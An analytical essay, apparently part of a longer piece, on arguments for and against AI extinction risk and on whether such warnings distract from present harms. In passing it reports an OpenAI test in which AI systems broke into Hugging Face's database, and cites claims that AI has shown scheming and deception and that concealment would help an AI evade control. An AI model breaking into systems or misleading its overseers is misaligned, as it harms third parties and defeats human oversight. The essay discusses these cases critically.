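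Hiltzik is right about the blame. In a post he quotes, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed AI for more than 40 years, also faults the people who "failed at engineering safe testing conditions". But people can be to blame for something they did not control. Engineers may be at fault when a dam bursts, but that doesn't mean they controlled the water. Hiltzik writes that the AI systems were still under their handlers' control, and in the same sentence that the handlers had taken their eyes off the ball. OpenAI ran a test to find out what its systems would do, and they broke into another company, Hugging Face. Unless OpenAI wanted that result, it did not have the kind of control that would reassure Hugging Face.

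Human carelessness is also central to the warnings Hiltzik rejects, so when he tells readers to worry about the humans, he is repeating half of Coxon's warning. Coxon accused two companies of racing to build self-improving machines and not acting responsibly. On this account, people lose control of a system because someone in a hurry removes a safeguard or stops watching, and the system is by then too capable for them to regain control. This could happen even if the software had no malice.

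Other sceptics have made a similar distinction between people and machines. Franzen worries less about AI killing humanity than about some humans using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. But *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a study in the Lancet named the malicious use of AI, along with nuclear war, as an extinction threat this century, though an unlikely one.

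The computer scientist Cal Newport objects more directly in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, where he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to create machines too capable for people to control. If he is right, Coxon's scenario fails however careless the companies are. His argument supports Hiltzik's conclusion better than Hiltzik's own does, but it assumes the technology will remain limited, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic that autumn made that assumption riskier.

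### Rogues, swarms and ELIZA

Mitchell's larger complaint is that AI researchers have always applied words like "thinking" and "understanding" too freely to processes that are very unlike human thought. The stories about OpenAI's hacking test continued the habit by describing rogue agents that escape from cages, form a swarm and scheme. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the field's name, which John McCarthy coined in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. She adds that scientists who talk of thinking machines draw on what their audiences remember from science fiction.

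Hiltzik supports this with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Even people who knew they were talking to a machine thought it showed human emotion. Weizenbaum concluded that such programs could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Uenuma, 2026, *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*).

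It's sensible to strip the motives out of these stories, because a break-in doesn't show that a system wanted to be free, and a reporter who writes "schemed" has added something to the facts. But a system did take information from Hugging Face's database, however anyone describes that system, while ELIZA's users were simply wrong about what was going on inside a simple program. The paper clip story also requires only a system that pursues a goal effectively and that nobody can stop, not one with feelings.

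Metaphors can also mislead by reassuring. Sayash Kapoor told Hiltzik's readers in 2022 that AI was a tool, like a telescope, but AI, unlike a telescope, can break into databases. Weizenbaum is also awkward to cite for reassurance. MIT News' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966* reports that he warned people against delegating important decisions to machines, which is a warning about giving up control.

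### Can people control these systems if they bother to?

Hiltzik says people can control AI systems, and cites researchers who have argued the same. It is plausible that leaving the safeguards on and having somebody watch would be enough to handle the incidents he describes. But as a general answer, this assumes that whoever is watching can see what the system is doing.

Vermeer lists concealment among the things a dangerous AI would need, and he writes in Scientific American that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. Mitchell would presumably object to the word "scheming", but an AI can mislead its overseer whatever we call the behavior. Control therefore depends on what the system can do as well as on how diligent its handlers are, although this doesn't show that today's systems would fool someone who was paying attention. Hiltzik considers only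 the handlers.

The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to another ability on the list, gaining control of systems. It involved only a database, not a chemical plant, and it reveals little about whether an AI could keep itself running without people. Still, OpenAI learned something by running a test, so Vermeer's "untestable" is too strong for at least some of the steps toward extinction.

### Does AI do anything on its own?

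Hiltzik's argument rests on a general claim, that "nothing AI does happens entirely on its own". He illustrates it with two discoveries that AI companies had boasted about. One was OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. A mathematician who had been working on the problem essentially accused the company of plagiarism. He and his colleagues had used an OpenAI system as a tool, which might explain how their ideas reached the company. OpenAI denied the accusation, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

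The other dispute is about a new enzyme that Anthropic said Claude had discovered. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had already found the pattern and had revealed its work to Claude while using Claude. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' transcripts, and that its biologists could not see them. Rodríguez Mestre's complaint and Anthropic's first point can both be true, since a team can find something before it publishes.

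The dispute was unresolved when Hiltzik wrote. If the accusers are right, the companies took credit for human work, which would be a good reason to distrust their next announcement but weaker evidence about what AI can do without such help.

The general claim that human activity lies behind whatever an AI system does is true, because people build every system and somebody has to start it. But it is true whether a person checks each step or gives one instruction and leaves. Hiltzik's own examples include managers who left their systems running unattended, and having a person start a system does little to protect the owner of a computer it affects.

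## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

In his October 2026 column, Hiltzik writes that extinction warnings distract "in a sense" from harms the AI industry already causes. His two examples are environmental damage from huge data centers and job losses. Ryan Calo was making this distraction argument in 2023. Hiltzik gives the argument one sentence, then complains that nearly every news site and cable show has taken up the doom story and that politicians are rushing to propose laws against AI research. If he's right, the warnings got a lot of attention, but that doesn't show that they drew it away from data centers or job losses.

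Other sceptics said much the same that autumn. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, went further than Hiltzik, writing that the constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse. Ball (2026) made the point in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

### The critics of 2023

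The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell whom Hiltzik quotes), objected within days. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. Hiltzik reached the same conclusion three years later when he told readers to worry about the humans. The four wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They complained that the letter's hype "steers the discourse" towards imaginary digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell, who worked at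 Hugging Face, told a reporter that "ignoring active harms right now" was a privilege some people don't have, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Bender and Alex Hanna developed the argument after the extinction statement, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They argued that companies publish alarming research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention" to imaginary scenarios, and then face little regulation of the real ones. Their example was the voluntary commitments AI executives made when they met President Biden in the summer of 2023, which Hanna and Bender considered toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers.

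That version is more useful than Hiltzik's because it specifies whose attention is diverted and who benefits. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, another response to the extinction statement, expressed concern about distracting the public and AI researchers as well as regulators. The general idea predates both letters. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Calo, who feared that misguided worries about AI would divert resources.

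### What would show a distraction?

The argument assumes that people have limited attention for AI's dangers and that extinction warnings take up much of it, leaving less for present harms.

A limit on attention is most plausible for institutions. A legislature has only so many hearing days and a research funder only so much money, but a reader who starts worrying about extinction can still worry about the electricity bill. Measuring how much attention the warnings take up would require counting hearings, proposed laws, grants or news stories. There is at least some evidence about the press. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to support their remark that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential-risk themes.

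The hardest part to show is that present harms have lost attention, because that requires estimating how much they would have received without the warnings. A smaller share of coverage doesn't prove a loss. Suppose a newspaper used to run ten AI stories a month, all about present harms, and now runs thirty, half about present harms and half about extinction. The share about present harms has halved, but the paper runs five more stories about them each month.

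*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also breaks the argument into premises and finds it largely unsupported. For policy and public debate, it relies on Grunewald, who found in 2023 that current harms were not being ignored even as interest in existential risk rose. That finding is relevant to Hanna and Bender's claim about regulators, but it is too old to settle what happened in the autumn of 2026. Other researchers disagree with it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential AI governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

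Hanna and Bender can call extinction warnings a distraction because they have already decided that the danger is imaginary. Someone who thinks the danger is real would say the attention is going where it should. Nobody says that flood warnings distract from potholes, even though the same council deals with both, because everyone agrees that floods happen. The distraction argument therefore isn't a reason to doubt the warnings, since it only works if there are other reasons to doubt them.

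### The experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings draw the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read the headlines and opening text of five stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took the headlines from real stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

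Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If the distraction argument holds for ordinary readers, people who have just read about extinction should rate the immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings.

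| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the number of tests because with that many, a few will look significant by luck. After the correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement about a type of risk instead of one chosen at random. The only increase in the table that clearly survived the correction was the 0.18 in the first row, so in that experiment reading about extinction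 made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing immediate harm.

As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The paper's title slightly overstates the finding. Hoes and Gilardi describe it better in their results, where they report no consistent evidence of a systematic distraction. This is still decent evidence against a simple version of Hiltzik's claim, in which people frightened of extinction forget about the threat to their jobs.

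The result is much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about both, whereas a committee chair with one afternoon to fill has to take time from one to give it to the other. Participants also read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from the weeks of widespread coverage in September 2026. None of them was acting as an editor or legislator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

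### Data centers and jobs in 2026

Hiltzik's two examples were odd choices because both were getting plenty of attention in 2026. Two days after Coxon resigned, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that much of the backlash against AI had so far been about tangible problems, namely lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. By then the public had been hearing warnings about extinction for more than three years.

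On November 3, eight weeks after the resignation, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers. They favored limits in 40, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five outright bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of certain developments. Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. The 2023 letter had asked AI labs to pause for the same length of time, but they didn't. Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests held earlier in the year.

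Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 71% of people in an October poll there supported a temporary ban on new data centers. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in the state after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Voters told reporters they worried about water, electricity, noise and land use, which are largely the environmental harms Hiltzik had in mind.

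Forty of the 41 results suggest that people had not forgotten about data centers. But the votes don't prove that the warnings drew no attention away from present harms. Campaigners had presumably been working on most of these measures long before September, and a town deciding what to build on its own land differs from Congress deciding what to regulate.

Jobs are a less clear case. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November report on missing white-collar work by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

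The researchers think AI may be responsible but caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree could also have contributed. Their more specific evidence for AI is that, in industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. This isn't conclusive either, because the industries that adopted AI fastest may also be the ones that hired too many beginners in 2021.

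Hiltzik lists job losses among the "real, present-day harms" as if the cause were settled, although in 2022 he had played down a forecast of mass automation. The report's researchers also say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired, so these aren't job losses in the ordinary sense. Television crews can't film a hiring slowdown the way they can film a factory closing, so it could easily escape notice for reasons unrelated to Jacob Coxon.

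Hanna and Bender's list of harms would have given Hiltzik better examples. Someone who is underpaid because of management software, or whose application for a flat is rejected by an automated system, may never find out why and can't put the matter on a local ballot. If extinction warnings are drawing attention away from anything, it is more likely to be harms like these than data centers. But people easily overlook such harms at any time, so a researcher would still have to show that the warnings made the neglect worse.

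### Could the fear help?

Brian Merchant agrees with Hiltzik on nearly every point here. In his September essay, Merchant tells readers that AI won't exterminate them and that they should worry about the people and corporations using it for surveillance and automation. He still accuses the industry of "doom marketing", but he thinks the idea that AI could kill everyone may strengthen the movement against the big technology companies.

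Hiltzik's explanation of why Coxon's warning spread widely when earlier ones hadn't counts against the distraction argument. The companies had become far richer, he writes, and people had learned more about how they behave, what AI was already doing to them and what data centers cost. On this account, present harms prepared the public to take the extinction warning seriously, and anger about one feeds anger about the other. Gonzalez (2026) similarly writes in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* that voters around the world have soured on AI over existential risk as well as jobs and energy use.

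Merchant says only that the fear may help. But a movement that recruits people through a belief he considers false could lose them when they stop believing it, or could end up demanding things that do nothing about surveillance.

That danger is less serious to the extent that both sets of worries call for the same rules. Stochastic Parrots had already proposed some of the measures in the pause letter, and its authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. Disclosure rules might also address both sets of worries. Hanna and Bender object that nobody can test OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 because the company won't describe its training data. METR, whose worries are very different, ran into a similar obstacle when Anthropic held back evidence. Liability for harm, which the pause letter also asked for, could cover a wrongful arrest as well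 as a break-in by an unattended AI system.

Some writers on the left treat AI risk as a political problem. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) urges unions and governments to confront AI's dangers together rather than dismiss them as hype. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that private companies shouldn't have this much power over the future, whether or not extinction is a real prospect. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial urging people to stop talking about doomsday, asked why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks.

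Sometimes they do have to choose, though, because some measures address only one kind of harm. Testing whether a new model could help make a pathogen does nothing for a worker whose employer's software underpays her. A government with a fixed number of inspectors has to decide how many to send to AI labs and how many to workplaces.
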